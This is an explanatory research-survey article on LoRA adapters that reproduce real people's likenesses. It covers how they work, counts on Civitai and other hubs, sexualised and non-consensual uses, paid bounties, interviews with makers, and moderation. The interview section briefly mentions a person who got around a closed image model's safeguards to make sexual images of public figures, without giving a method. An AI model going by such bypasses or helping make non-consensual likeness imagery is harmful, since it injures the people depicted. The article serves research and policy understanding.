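# Fine-tuned adapters that imitate real people, and how model hubs govern them

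## What an adapter is and why imitating one person became cheap

A likeness adapter is a small file that makes a general-purpose AI model reproduce one identifiable real person. It works only when loaded onto a much larger model, usually one that turns written descriptions into pictures. Together they can produce new images of that person on request. Most of these files use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique Microsoft researchers published in 2021 to save storage when customising language models. People share the files on model hubs, which are public websites for uploading and downloading AI models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 models on these hubs that were built to depict identifiable people.

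### Models, weights and fine-tuning

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in rectangular grids, or matrices. The model turns an input into an output by multiplying it by one matrix after another, with simpler operations in between. Training sets the weights. Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures and adjusts the weights until the model can predict the noise and remove it. The trained model can then start with only noise and a caption and gradually produce a new picture.

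Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers. Users reach these closed models through a website or programming interface, and the developer can filter both requests and outputs. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model on their own machine, where the developer can't monitor its use. Stable Diffusion became the first widely used open-weight image model in August 2022. Flux, from Black Forest Labs, followed two years later.

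Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. For example, a user who wants better pictures of livestock might fine-tune a model on images of cows (Hawkins and colleagues). Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each customised version is as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calculates the storage this requires for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. One copy took up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred customised copies would need 35 terabytes. With the paper's method, the hundred would need only about 354 gigabytes, because they could all share one original and each would add just 35 megabytes.

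### How LoRA shrinks the file

The saving comes from leaving the original weights alone. Let $W_0$ be one matrix in the base model, the full model to which the adapter will be added. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and learns a correction to it, stored as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, then $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. Whoever trains the adapter chooses $r$, which is called its rank. Training adjusts only the entries of $A$ and $B$, so the number of trained values falls from $d_{in} \times d_{out}$ to $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*).

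A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in large models, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 1 for every 128 in the original. Rank 16 is also the most common choice. As part of its work on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 63,288 image adapters on one large hub. The team could read the rank of about nine adapters in ten, and nearly half of those had rank 16 (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*).

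| Rank | Trained numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Fraction of the original | Share of adapters surveyed by Africa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,768 | 1 in 512 | 17.5% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 1 in 256 | 3.3% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 1 in 128 | 47.4% |
| 32 | 262,144 | 1 in 64 | 14.8% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 1 in 32 | 5.2% |

Two thin matrices cannot express every possible correction, but Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting an already capable model takes only a simple one. Their experiments supported this, showing that a rank of one or two could suffice for GPT-3 matrices whose full rank is 12,288. Reproducing a face also seems to take only a simple correction. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, used a public research collection of 64,974 rank-1 adapters, each trained to reproduce one synthetic face. Each adapter fits into 312 rows of 320 numbers, or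 just under 100,000 numbers.

Adapter files in everyday use tend to be bigger, and published sizes vary widely. Africa and colleagues mention a few megabytes per task, while *SwiftDiffusion* (2024), a study of commercial image services, puts each adapter at a few hundred megabytes. Differences in rank, the size of the base model, and the number of its matrices that the adapter corrects each explain part of the gap.

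### How a word comes to mean one person

LoRA explains why the file is small, but the file's ability to capture a person owes more to research on personalisation. An image model can generate a dog from the word "dog", but it has no word for one particular dog, and even a long description will produce a different animal. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem by fine-tuning a model to link a new word to a single subject, which the paper compares to adding an entry to the model's dictionary. The test subjects were pets and belongings such as backpacks and sunglasses. The fine-tuned model could generate an image of a particular dog getting a haircut without training on a photograph of that dog getting one.

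The model could do so because it kept its general knowledge of dogs and haircuts. Similarly, a base model has already learned from its training pictures how people's faces turn and catch the light, so fine-tuning only has to add what distinguishes one face from others. The original DreamBooth method changed the whole model. After developers adapted LoRA from language models to image models, what fine-tuning added could be stored in a separate file.

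Africa and colleagues offer a simplified account of what such a file does inside one layer of the model. Suppose the correction has rank 1, and let $x$ be the signal that enters the layer. The adapter then adds

$$\Delta W x = \gamma\,(a^{\top}x)\,w$$

Here $a$ stands for a cue, and $a^{\top}x$ measures how much of that cue the signal contains. The adapter pushes the layer's output in the direction $w$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. When a prompt includes the bound word, often called a trigger word, $a^{\top}x$ is large and the output moves toward the subject. If nothing in the prompt resembles the cue, $a^{\top}x$ is close to zero and the base model behaves much as before. Actual adapters are more complicated because they correct many layers at once, and the new word can interfere with old ones. Ruiz and colleagues saw fine-tuned models gradually lose the ability to draw other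 members of the subject's class.

### What it costs

Hawkins and colleagues report that making a likeness adapter takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer. They took these figures from uploaders' descriptions, a hub's guidance and online tutorials, one of which advertised the 15-minute time. Because they did not train any adapters themselves, the figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Some of the most popular adapters used around 200 photographs, a number still available for anyone with an active social media account. Laboratory results also suggest that few photographs are enough, since Ruiz and colleagues needed only a handful per subject.

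Personalising a model also used to require advanced technical knowledge, but programs with graphical interfaces now let people do it without that (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*). Someone who downloads a finished adapter doesn't have to supply photographs or do any training, because the maker has already done that work.

### Loading, weighting and stacking

To use an adapter, software multiplies $B$ by $A$ and adds the result to $W_0$. Hu and colleagues point out that one can subtract $BA$ to recover the base model exactly, then add a different adapter. Users can also adjust an adapter's strength with a weight $s$, where 0 leaves the base model unchanged and 1 applies the full correction.

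Nothing limits the sum to one correction. Loading several adapters at once, or merging them into the model, is called stacking:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_i s_i B_i A_i$$

A user might load an adapter for a person at weight 0.8 and one for a watercolour style at 0.5, and ask for a portrait. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024) describes this method, linear merging, as the prevalent way to combine adapters. Although the corrections add up exactly, the effect on the picture is not the sum of their separate effects. Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou (2026), in *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting*, describe the usual problem as interference, in which each concept degrades the others and faces drift from their originals. One common convention protects the base model by making the weights sum to 1, but three equally weighted adapters then get only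 a third each, and *Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025) notes that an adapter loses its individual character as its weight falls.

How often people stack adapters varies between services. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, analysed 68,195 processing records from Alibaba's commercial image service in late 2024. Of these records, 22.3% loaded an adapter, only 1.6% loaded more than one, and none loaded more than six. *SwiftDiffusion* found that over 90% of requests used two adapters in one of the two services it studied. Both studies cover company servers, so they don't show how often people stack adapters at home.

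In the Alibaba data, stacked adapters shared the same main base model in 90.6% of cases. This is to be expected, because $BA$ must have the same shape as the $W_0$ it corrects, so an adapter made for one model family often won't fit another. Stacking also complicates safety tuning (training that makes a model refuse or become unable to produce certain outputs), because the people tuning the base model cannot know which corrections users will add later.

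### What a hub provides

In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) treat hubs as a new kind of user-generated content platform, defined by outsiders uploading models. Hugging Face, founded in New York in 2016, hosts models for purposes ranging from translation to image recognition. Civitai, which dates from 2022, specialises in image generation. Wagner and Cetinic counted 232,164 items on Civitai up to January 2025, of which 94% were adapters and about 4% were checkpoints, which are models that can produce images on their own.

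A hub's basic service is storing models for download, and it also helps visitors find them. Each upload has a page with a description (a "model card" on Hugging Face), and on Civitai the uploader can add searchable tags, trigger words and sample images that show what the adapter does. Visitors can leave comments and see how many others have downloaded the file. Some hubs also run models on rented or in-house servers, so visitors can generate pictures on the site without downloading the model. When Gorwa and Veale surveyed the field in November 2023, Hugging Face and Civitai both offered this in some form, but GitHub, the general software platform, did not.

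*Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) attributes much of LoRA's popularity to this arrangement, because users can keep a separate light module for each subject and public repositories make the modules easy to share and reuse. But the uploader supplies nearly all the information on an adapter's page. Africa and colleagues found detailed training records in 21% of the adapters they surveyed. Another 45% recorded little beyond the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word. Moderators rely heavily on these descriptions, according to Qiu and colleagues, and an uploader who wants to mislead them can write a false one.

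### How an adapter differs from a fake image

An adapter is a tool for making fake photographs, and Hawkins and colleagues call the number of images it can produce potentially limitless. A single fake photograph, by contrast, shows one scene and is gone once every copy is deleted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) analyzed paid requests on Civitai and found that most were for a LoRA, which suggests that buyers want something reusable as well as particular pictures.

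The file also contains no viewable image. It is a set of matrices, and an image exists only once someone combines it with a base model and a prompt. Even so, whether the file "contains" the person is not fully settled. Gorwa and Veale point out that generative models can memorise parts of their training data, and argue that where a simple prompt reproduces that material, hosting the model amounts to hosting the material. They also describe looser cases, in which the output matches no single training item but plainly derives from the training data, such as when a voice model generates sentences the voice's owner never said.

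A closed image service can screen each request, but someone who has downloaded a base model and an adapter can generate images on a home computer with no connection to the hub or the developer, and with only the filters they choose to install. Removing the adapter from a hub stops new downloads there, but existing copies still work.

### What people use adapters for

Most uses of the technique have nothing to do with real people. *Stylus* (2024) sorted 76,000 public adapters by purpose, after excluding those labelled unsuitable for work. Characters and celebrities made up 70%, mainly figures from anime and games, while visual styles made up 13% and clothing 8%. Tsoumplekas and colleagues mention virtual fitting rooms and illustrated stories, where a character has to look the same in every picture. In medicine, *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025) applied DreamBooth's word-binding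 to scans, and *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used LoRA to teach a language model to write doctors' notes while training under 1% of its weights.

Likeness adapters have legitimate uses. People can train one on their own face, and an actor can agree to let a studio train one. But $A$ and $B$ contain no record of whether the subject consented. An adapter made with permission can be identical to one made without it, so enforcing a rule that depends on consent requires evidence from outside the file.

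### Where someone could intervene

Someone could intervene at four points before a fake picture appears. The developer of the base model can leave certain material out of the training data or apply safety tuning before release. This affects every later user, but it happens only once, and Africa and colleagues note that harmful fine-tuning can put back what the developer left out.

Software can examine the weights in an adapter file for signs of what the adapter learned, without relying on the uploader's description or generating a picture. Avoiding generation matters where the picture would be illegal.

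Hubs can refuse an upload, hide it from search, restrict who may download it or close the uploader's account. Gorwa and Veale describe Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" because so much of the traffic in open models passes through it. But a hub controls only what is on its own servers, and people also share adapters privately.

The last stage is the output. Social networks and other sites can look for synthetic images and remove them, whatever tool produced them. One of their standard methods compares each upload with a database of known illegal images. It detects copies of those images, but Africa and colleagues observe that it cannot flag newly generated ones.

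## Counts of adapters of real people on public hubs

By the start of 2025, people had uploaded roughly 34,000 likeness adapters to Civitai. That figure is fairly reliable for openly labelled files, because two research teams reached almost the same total from different labels. Researchers know much less about other hubs, and nobody has counted the files people keep on their own computers or share privately.

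Both teams worked from metadata, the information a hub stores about each file, such as its name, tags, uploader and number of downloads. They finished before Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. After the ban was announced, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) amended their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, to note that Civitai would remove every model they had analysed there. The two counts are therefore a baseline for what a large hub held while it still allowed likeness adapters.

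### Two counts of the same hub

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to collect all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. An initial check found that the models were almost always designed to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually named in the title. Four in five were LoRAs, but the tag can also appear on other kinds of file, including checkpoints, so the total is slightly higher than the number of adapters.

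Wagner and Cetinic worked from the whole catalogue, collecting the records of 231,252 models as of 19 January 2025. Of these, 221,304 were adapters and 9,948 were checkpoints. Each record has a "person of interest" flag that shows whether the model imitates a real person. The flag was on for 33,804 of the adapters (15.27%).

| | Hawkins and colleagues | Wagner and Cetinic |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Celebrity" tag | "Person of interest" flag |
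| Source of the label | Uploader | Hub's own record |
| Files searched | All models on Civitai | Adapters on Civitai |
| Latest data | December 2024 | January 2025 |
| Models of real people | 34,439 | 33,804 |

### Why the totals nearly agree

The totals differ by 635, which is less than 2%. Much of the agreement comes from the two teams studying the same hub over almost the same period. The labels also tend to apply to the same files. People who upload an adapter of a famous actor have an obvious reason to tag it "Celebrity", because they want visitors to find it. Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people before the ban, so it had its own reason to record which models depicted them.

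Neither paper explains how Civitai set the flag. If the hub relied on uploaders' tags or declarations, both teams were partly counting the same statements, so their similar totals are weaker confirmation than two independent counts would be. The labels may also have picked out different models, since neither team reported how many models carried both.

That overlap would have been useful. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and checking how many animals appear in both. Applied here, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the two counts and $m$ as the number of models in both, the estimate of all likeness models on the hub would be

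$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If a hypothetical 30,000 models had carried both labels, the estimate would be about 38,800. With a hypothetical overlap of 25,000, it would be about 46,600. The formula also assumes that having one label makes a model no more likely to have the other, which is almost certainly false here. A model with a celebrity's name in its title is likely to get both labels, while an adapter of an unnamed private person may get neither. Under those conditions, the formula's estimate is too low. Some tagged models may not depict a real person, but the undercount is probably larger than this overcount, so 34,000 is best treated as a minimum for Civitai.

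### A smaller sample, labelled by hand

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. They kept only models with at least 250 total downloads on Civitai or 10 in the past month on Hugging Face, and on Civitai they included only LoRAs. This left 15,349 models, and they judged from each one's name and description whether it depicted a real person.

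| Base model family | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11.2%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35.3%) |

The four cells add up to 2,081 likeness models, although the paper also gives a total of 2,083. Hugging Face had 197 of them, far fewer than Civitai, but that count covers only models in regular use whose names included their base model. It is also out of date, since people moved some models to Hugging Face after Civitai's ban.

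The same restriction affects the Civitai column. The search found 1,884 likeness models there, compared with 34,439 under the "Celebrity" tag, so most of the tagged models evidently didn't have the base model in their name or had fewer than 250 downloads. The hand-labelled set is good evidence of how likeness models differ, but a poor basis for estimating how many exist.

Flux came out in August 2024, and by the end of the year its likeness adapters in the sample had 721,705 downloads on Civitai. That was nearly as many as the 759,049 for Stable Diffusion likeness adapters, which had been on the site much longer. In December 2024, likeness adapters made up 44.3% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai. If the 250-download threshold also applied to this figure, it covers only LoRAs that quickly reached that threshold, and the share among all uploads that month could have been different.

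Uploads of "Celebrity" models also jumped in August 2024, and uploaders added almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Flux was responsible. The timing fits, but Civitai as a whole was growing quickly. Users posted 3.5 million images in July 2024 and 5.5 million in December, according to figures from Wagner and Cetinic. This growth could explain part of the rise in uploads, but it can't easily explain why likeness adapters took up a growing share of Flux LoRAs. The growing share is therefore better evidence that Flux contributed to the rise.

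A typical likeness adapter was less popular than other adapters in the sample. Among Flux LoRAs on Civitai, likeness adapters were 35% of the files but received 21% of the downloads, probably because an adapter for one person interests only people who want pictures of that person, while one for a lighting effect can be useful to almost anyone.

### Who the adapters depict

Nearly all of them depict women, and Hawkins and colleagues found this by every measure they tried:

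| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gender tags on "Celebrity" models | 6,883 | 99 |
| Hand-labelled likeness models | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Civitai downloads of hand-labelled likeness models | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models | 97 | 1 |

The other two models in the top hundred depicted mixed groups. The researchers inferred gender from names and web searches, and most "Celebrity" models had no gender tag. Mistakes in classifying gender couldn't produce a gap this wide, though.

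Of the hundred most downloaded models, 46 depicted people who work in film or television, 25 depicted musicians, 14 depicted performers in adult films, and 13 depicted internet personalities. Together the hundred had about 1.43 million downloads, just under a tenth of the total. The rest were spread over more than 34,000 models, which averaged about 390 downloads each. A hub that removed only the adapters of its most popular subjects would have kept the models that accounted for most downloads.

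Wagner and Cetinic looked beyond the top hundred by asking language models to identify each person from the adapter's name and tags. Actors were the most common group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. Most subjects had links to wealthy countries, particularly the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The Japanese group included many voice actors, which Wagner and Cetinic connect to the country's anime and games industries.

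The number of separate people is much less certain than the number of adapters. In the first version of their paper, Wagner and Cetinic used a single language model, removed fictional characters and uncertain cases, and counted 16,078 distinct names. In the revised version, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026, they counted 8,243 individuals in the same collection of adapters. For the revision, they queried three language models and kept a person only if at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender.

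The smaller number includes only people whom several language models could identify with some confidence. The larger one probably includes misidentifications, and perhaps some people counted twice under different spellings. But the true number could be higher than either, because both methods discard anyone the language models didn't recognise. A stricter filter makes the list more accurate but also skews it further towards famous people.

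### Who uploads them

The 34,439 "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, or about 12 per account on average. Hawkins and colleagues found that 1,397 accounts, just under half, had uploaded one model each. The rest had therefore uploaded 96% of the models, or more than 23 each on average. One account had uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues propose banning users as one way to slow the supply, and the figures give this some support. Action against half the accounts would have covered nearly all the models. But that half is about 1,400 accounts, and the most prolific one uploaded less than 3% of the models. The paper doesn't report how many models the top ten or top hundred accounts had uploaded, which a hub would need to know before relying on a few bans. One person can also run several accounts.

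Tips explain little of this effort. Visitors could tip uploaders in Buzz, Civitai's virtual currency, and likeness models had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in total, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* documents that Civitai also let users pay for custom work.

### Signs of sexual use

Hawkins and colleagues looked for signs of sexual purpose in the models' metadata rather than generate images, for ethical reasons. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 8.6% had a tag identifying the subject as a porn performer. Explicit tags such as "nude" and "nsfw" (not safe for work) were rare, at 0.2% and 0.1%.

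These percentages are hard to convert into a rate of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or synthetic sexual images of someone who hasn't agreed to them. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use, and an adapter with no sexual tags can still produce sexual images when combined with a suitable base model. On the other hand, "sexy" may describe an ordinary glamour photograph, and some uploaders mentioned pornography only to discourage it.

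Training an adapter requires a caption for each picture, and many people use software to write them. Some adapter files retain these captions, and Wagner and Cetinic used them to identify the captioning software for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded items on Civitai. More than 70% of those matched software trained on the tags of an anime image board, whose vocabulary includes many sexual terms, while 14% matched a general-purpose alternative.

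Of the models with readable captions, about half contained at least one sexual tag. Around 5.6% contained terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of children, and 2.1% contained the word "rape". These shares cover adapters of every kind, many of them for drawn characters. For adapters of real people, the paper reports only that 42.6% included tags from the image board. Those tags also cover hair, clothing and backgrounds, so the figure doesn't measure how many had sexual training pictures. It suggests that many makers ran photographs of real people through software whose vocabulary came from an anime site with a great deal of pornography.

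The images posted on Civitai also became more sexual over time. In a collection of more than 40 million images, the share that Civitai rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This category covers everything above the mildest rating, including revealing clothing and some violence. Civitai assigned the ratings partly with automatic classifiers, which wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. The trend is still too large to dismiss, because the total number of images grew about 200-fold and the number of sexual images grew faster.

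But the ratings provide little information about likeness adapters. Most of the images could show invented people or cartoon characters, and the hub's rules kept openly sexual pictures of real people off the site, so anyone who made such pictures at home would have had to post them elsewhere.

### What the counts leave out

The largest gap in these counts is private adapters, which people keep to themselves or send to a few others in a closed group. Hawkins and colleagues think that their count is "likely just the tip of the iceberg". This is plausible because adapters are easy to make, but metadata from public hubs can't be used to estimate how many private ones exist.

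Even on a public hub, a count depends on how models are labeled. Some uploaders disguise the person's name, according to Wagner and Cetinic, and others may leave off the relevant tag. The hub can also change the labels. By April 2025, Civitai had removed the "celebrity" tag from certain models under pressure from payment companies but left the adapters available. Repeating the original search then would have wrongly suggested that supply had fallen. A one-time snapshot also misses any model that the hub or uploader had already deleted.

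Downloads are a rough guide to use, because a downloaded file may go unused or make thousands of pictures. The total can include repeated downloads by the same person, and it may leave out people who generated pictures on the hub's own servers. Comparing hubs is harder still, because Civitai reported downloads over a model's lifetime and Hugging Face reported only the past month's.

The counts also don't show whether anyone consented. Hawkins and colleagues found no reference to the subject's consent in any of the model cards they examined. It is very unlikely that thousands of actors and musicians agreed and no uploader mentioned it. For a single adapter, though, the lack of a statement is weaker evidence, because someone who uploads a model of their own face might not bother to say they consented.

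### Counts since the ban

No published count has repeated either method since May 2025. In October 2026, Qiu and colleagues were still citing 33,804 as the large-scale figure.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) provide the nearest thing to an update in *Monet*, which covers harmful image models on eight hubs, with data up to 31 May 2026. They searched the hubs for 99 keywords taken from the hubs' own rules and used a language model to classify the results. This produced 23,947 models, of which 935 were in the category for real-person likenesses and deepfakes.

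The figures of 34,000 and 935 can't show whether the supply has grown or shrunk since the ban, because the 935 found by Wang and colleagues covers only search results that openly advertised a real person's likeness. A search for words such as "nudify" will miss an adapter whose page has only a person's name and a portrait. The classifier also excluded doubtful cases by keeping a category only when it was highly confident. However, Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model separately, as well as copies on different hubs, which raises the total.

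### People with small followings

The label "Celebrity" is misleading for some of the people depicted. Hawkins and colleagues found 1,165 models with a tag for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for Twitch and 287 for TikTok. Together, these models make up at most 6.6% of the total. Many internet personalities have millions of followers, but at least one subject had fewer than 10,000 on Instagram. Wagner and Cetinic likewise object to the name of Civitai's "celebrity-creator leaderboard", because the adapters behind it depicted people such as YouTubers and Instagram users with little public record.

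Wang and colleagues identified 16 models whose uploaders named a particular online content creator and said the training pictures came from that person's social media. The number is small, but it counts only cases where uploaders volunteered this information, which they had little reason to do.

These cases show that people with small followings appear on public hubs, but not how often. The methods make that hard to measure because uploaders may not tag an unknown person as a celebrity, and a language model can't name someone who isn't in its training data.

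In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from an anonymous forum where people request fake sexual images. They found 24,105 such images and videos, and classified 55.8% as showing people who weren't celebrities. They also examined the adapters that forum users linked to. Of the models that their publishers described as sexual, 864 were LoRAs of specific people, and 98.6% of those depicted female celebrities.

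The finished pictures mostly showed private people, while the shared adapters almost all showed famous ones. The 55.8% is approximate, since the classifier was right for 88 of 100 test images and may have missed minor celebrities. The forum also exists to take requests, which probably attracts people who want pictures of someone they know. Still, the contrast is large. Cui and colleagues reasonably suggest that an adapter of a famous person is worth sharing because it is useful to many strangers, while few people outside a private person's circle would look for an adapter of them. Newer tools can also edit or animate a single photograph, so someone targeting a classmate or colleague may not need an adapter.

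## Studies of the people who commission and make these adapters

In October 2023, Civitai introduced bounties, a feature that let users pay others to make an adapter. A user described the request, attached example pictures and offered a reward in Buzz, the site's virtual currency. Other users submitted entries, and the requester picked one or more winners. Soon after the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many bounties were for adapters of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for an adapter of a private person with no significant public presence online.

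These requests are public, so researchers can count them and see what people wanted, but not why. To learn why, researchers have had to rely on interviews and surveys, where people choose how much to admit.

### What people paid for

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, by Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, covers 4,847 bounties dated from October 2023 to January 2025. The most common requests were for LoRAs (2,984) and images (1,475). Requesters had already paid out on 84% of the bounties.

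Bounties of all kinds, not only those for real people, paid an average of $6.00 for sexually explicit requests and $5.30 for the rest. They totaled about $27,000 over 15 months, which is less than one modest full-time salary in the United States. Comments on some bounties suggest that the true total is higher because requesters paid extra entrants outside the system, but few people could have made a living from bounties.

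### Picking out the requests for real people

Civitai rates pictures on a scale from PG to XXX. Ghosh and colleagues classified a bounty as explicit if any of its example pictures was rated R or above, a range that starts with partial nudity and adult themes. They then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to identify requests to depict a real person. For non-explicit bounties, they gave it the title, description and pictures. In a test on 150 of these, its labels matched a human annotator's on all 12 requests for real people.

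GPT-4.1 screened the explicit bounties using only their titles and descriptions, because OpenAI's models refused to process very explicit pictures. The annotator then checked every bounty the model had flagged in either group and rejected 23 that didn't target a real person.

| | Milder bounties | Explicit bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,752 | 2,095 |
| What GPT-4.1 examined | Text and pictures | Text only |
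| Flagged as a real person | 315 | 31 |
| Confirmed by the annotator | 299 | 24 |
| Confirmed share of total | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| Confirmed requests with Civitai's real-person notice | 85.6% | 58.3% |

The explicit group included 24 requests for real people, but it would have included about 228 if real people had been as common there as in the milder group. Part of that gap is probably real, because Civitai's rules discouraged open requests for explicit content of real people. But screening by text alone would miss requests that included photographs of someone but not the person's name, and nobody checked the explicit bounties that GPT-4.1 did not flag. The collection also lacks bounties that disappeared from the site before January 2025. The total of 323 is therefore a minimum, and explicit requests are probably the most undercounted.

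The "milder" label describes only the example pictures. A buyer could attach ordinary portraits, ask for nudity in the description and still be in the milder group, so the 24 explicit requests don't measure how many buyers had a sexual purpose.

Of the 323 requests, 289 were for women and 31 for men. Of the 24 explicit requests, 23 were for women. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers.

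### The notice and the August 2024 ban

On some bounties for real people, Civitai displayed a notice to entrants that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were acceptable. The notice also gave the person depicted, or a legal representative, a way to request removal. It was missing from about 43 of the 299 milder requests (14%) and 10 of the 24 explicit ones (42%). The size of this difference is uncertain because each explicit request changes the second percentage by about four points.

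Civitai has not published how it decided where to show the notice. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it either detected real people automatically or relied on requesters to declare them. If it relied on requesters, that could explain why the notice appeared less often on explicit requests, since anyone who declared a real person and attached explicit pictures would be reporting their own violation. The notice also did little to help a person who never learned that the bounty existed.

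In August 2024, Civitai changed its terms to prohibit bounties for real people. Requests continued, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. The ban may have reduced their number, but the study doesn't show whether it did, because it charts explicit bounties by week but not requests for real people. The rule covered only bounties. Until the site-wide ban of May 2025, people could still upload and download adapters of real people that hadn't been commissioned through a bounty.

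### Claims of consent

In three of the 323 cases, the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures. The discussion under one of these requests suggested that the requester was open to explicit results. In one other case, after other users questioned the ethics of the request, the requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife.

Some claims like these are probably true. The interviewees in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) included two sex workers who used AI to make pictures of themselves, one of them to save the cost of a photographer. But Civitai had no procedure for verifying such claims, and the woman described as a wife had no way to confirm or deny the one about her. The only check came from other users, who could do no more than ask whether a claim was true.

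A hub could check whether an account holder is the person depicted by comparing the example pictures with a live picture of the account holder. If the adapter depicts the account holder's spouse, the hub would have to contact the spouse separately, without relying on contact details from the account holder. One of the sex workers told Mink and colleagues that companies had slipped AI rights into performers' contracts, so a valid signature might belong to someone who never knowingly agreed. A person may also agree to portraits but not to sexual images, and the same adapter can produce both.

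### What makers say about their reasons

Between April and August 2025, Mink and colleagues interviewed 28 people in 13 countries who made sexual content with AI. Most came from online communities whose rules prohibit sharing non-consensual intimate imagery. Eleven had coding experience, and eight worked in the technology industry. Many wanted sexual material they couldn't find elsewhere, usually featuring invented characters. Others saw making it as art, enjoyed the technical challenge or wanted the company of people who shared their interests. Some sold their work, mostly as a sideline or to cover the cost of running the software.

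Three participants disclosed that they had made NCII, though none had mentioned it on the screening form. Two of them had trained adapters of real people:

- One noticed that no LoRA of a particular celebrity existed, made one and posted it on a public forum. This participant talked about being bored with pornography and wanting to try new things, but later denied having made any sexual content when the interviewer asked about personal limits.
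- Another took a commission from a client who supplied a folder of pictures of a stranger. The participant helped train an adapter on them and never asked what the client did with it.

The third participant got around the safeguards of a closed image model to make sexual pictures of public figures. This participant tests AI systems for a living and claimed to be exposing their weaknesses, but the posts typically gave only the model's name.

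None of the three described wanting to hurt the people they depicted, and none commented on the harm of NCII. This doesn't show that malice is rare, because someone with a grudge has little reason to join a community that prohibits NCII, and even less reason to tell a researcher about it. Mink and colleagues expect that participants under-reported what they had done. Their findings match those of an earlier study, *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), in which interviews with ten perpetrators pointed to curiosity and bonding with peers. Interviews with so few people can identify motives but can't show how common each one is.

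The interviews also show that makers who refuse to produce NCII still get requests for it. Two participants had turned down paid requests, including one for sexual pictures of the client's relative. One participant, who had built an image generator, said that users asked for an undressing feature more than anything else. This developer refused to add one and didn't let users upload photographs.

### What makers think of the rules

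Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and release image models, nearly all as a hobby. They showed participants a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules, which prohibited models of real individuals, among other types. Twelve participants agreed that hubs must ban models capable of serious harm. Seven objected to strict rules, partly because they couldn't be sure their own models were safe. They worked from other people's base models and couldn't see what users did with a model after release. One participant thought makers should build models responsibly but users should answer for how they use them.

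Another participant trained models on photographs of football players to make memes for fans, and felt that a ban on real people would block harmless jokes. Hubs have to take this objection seriously, because most of the bounties for real people also had mild example pictures, and a reviewer can't tell from a portrait whether the buyer wants to make a joke. A different participant blamed offensive models on audience demand and remarked that "ethics are boring".

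Kang and colleagues also found that makers look for ideas that a hub doesn't have yet, and one wouldn't release a model if something similar already existed. The participant who made the celebrity LoRA that was missing from the hub reasoned similarly. This may help explain why the likeness adapters on Civitai covered thousands of people, because a maker who wants recognition gains more from the first adapter of a minor actress than from another of a star.

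### Surveys of the general public

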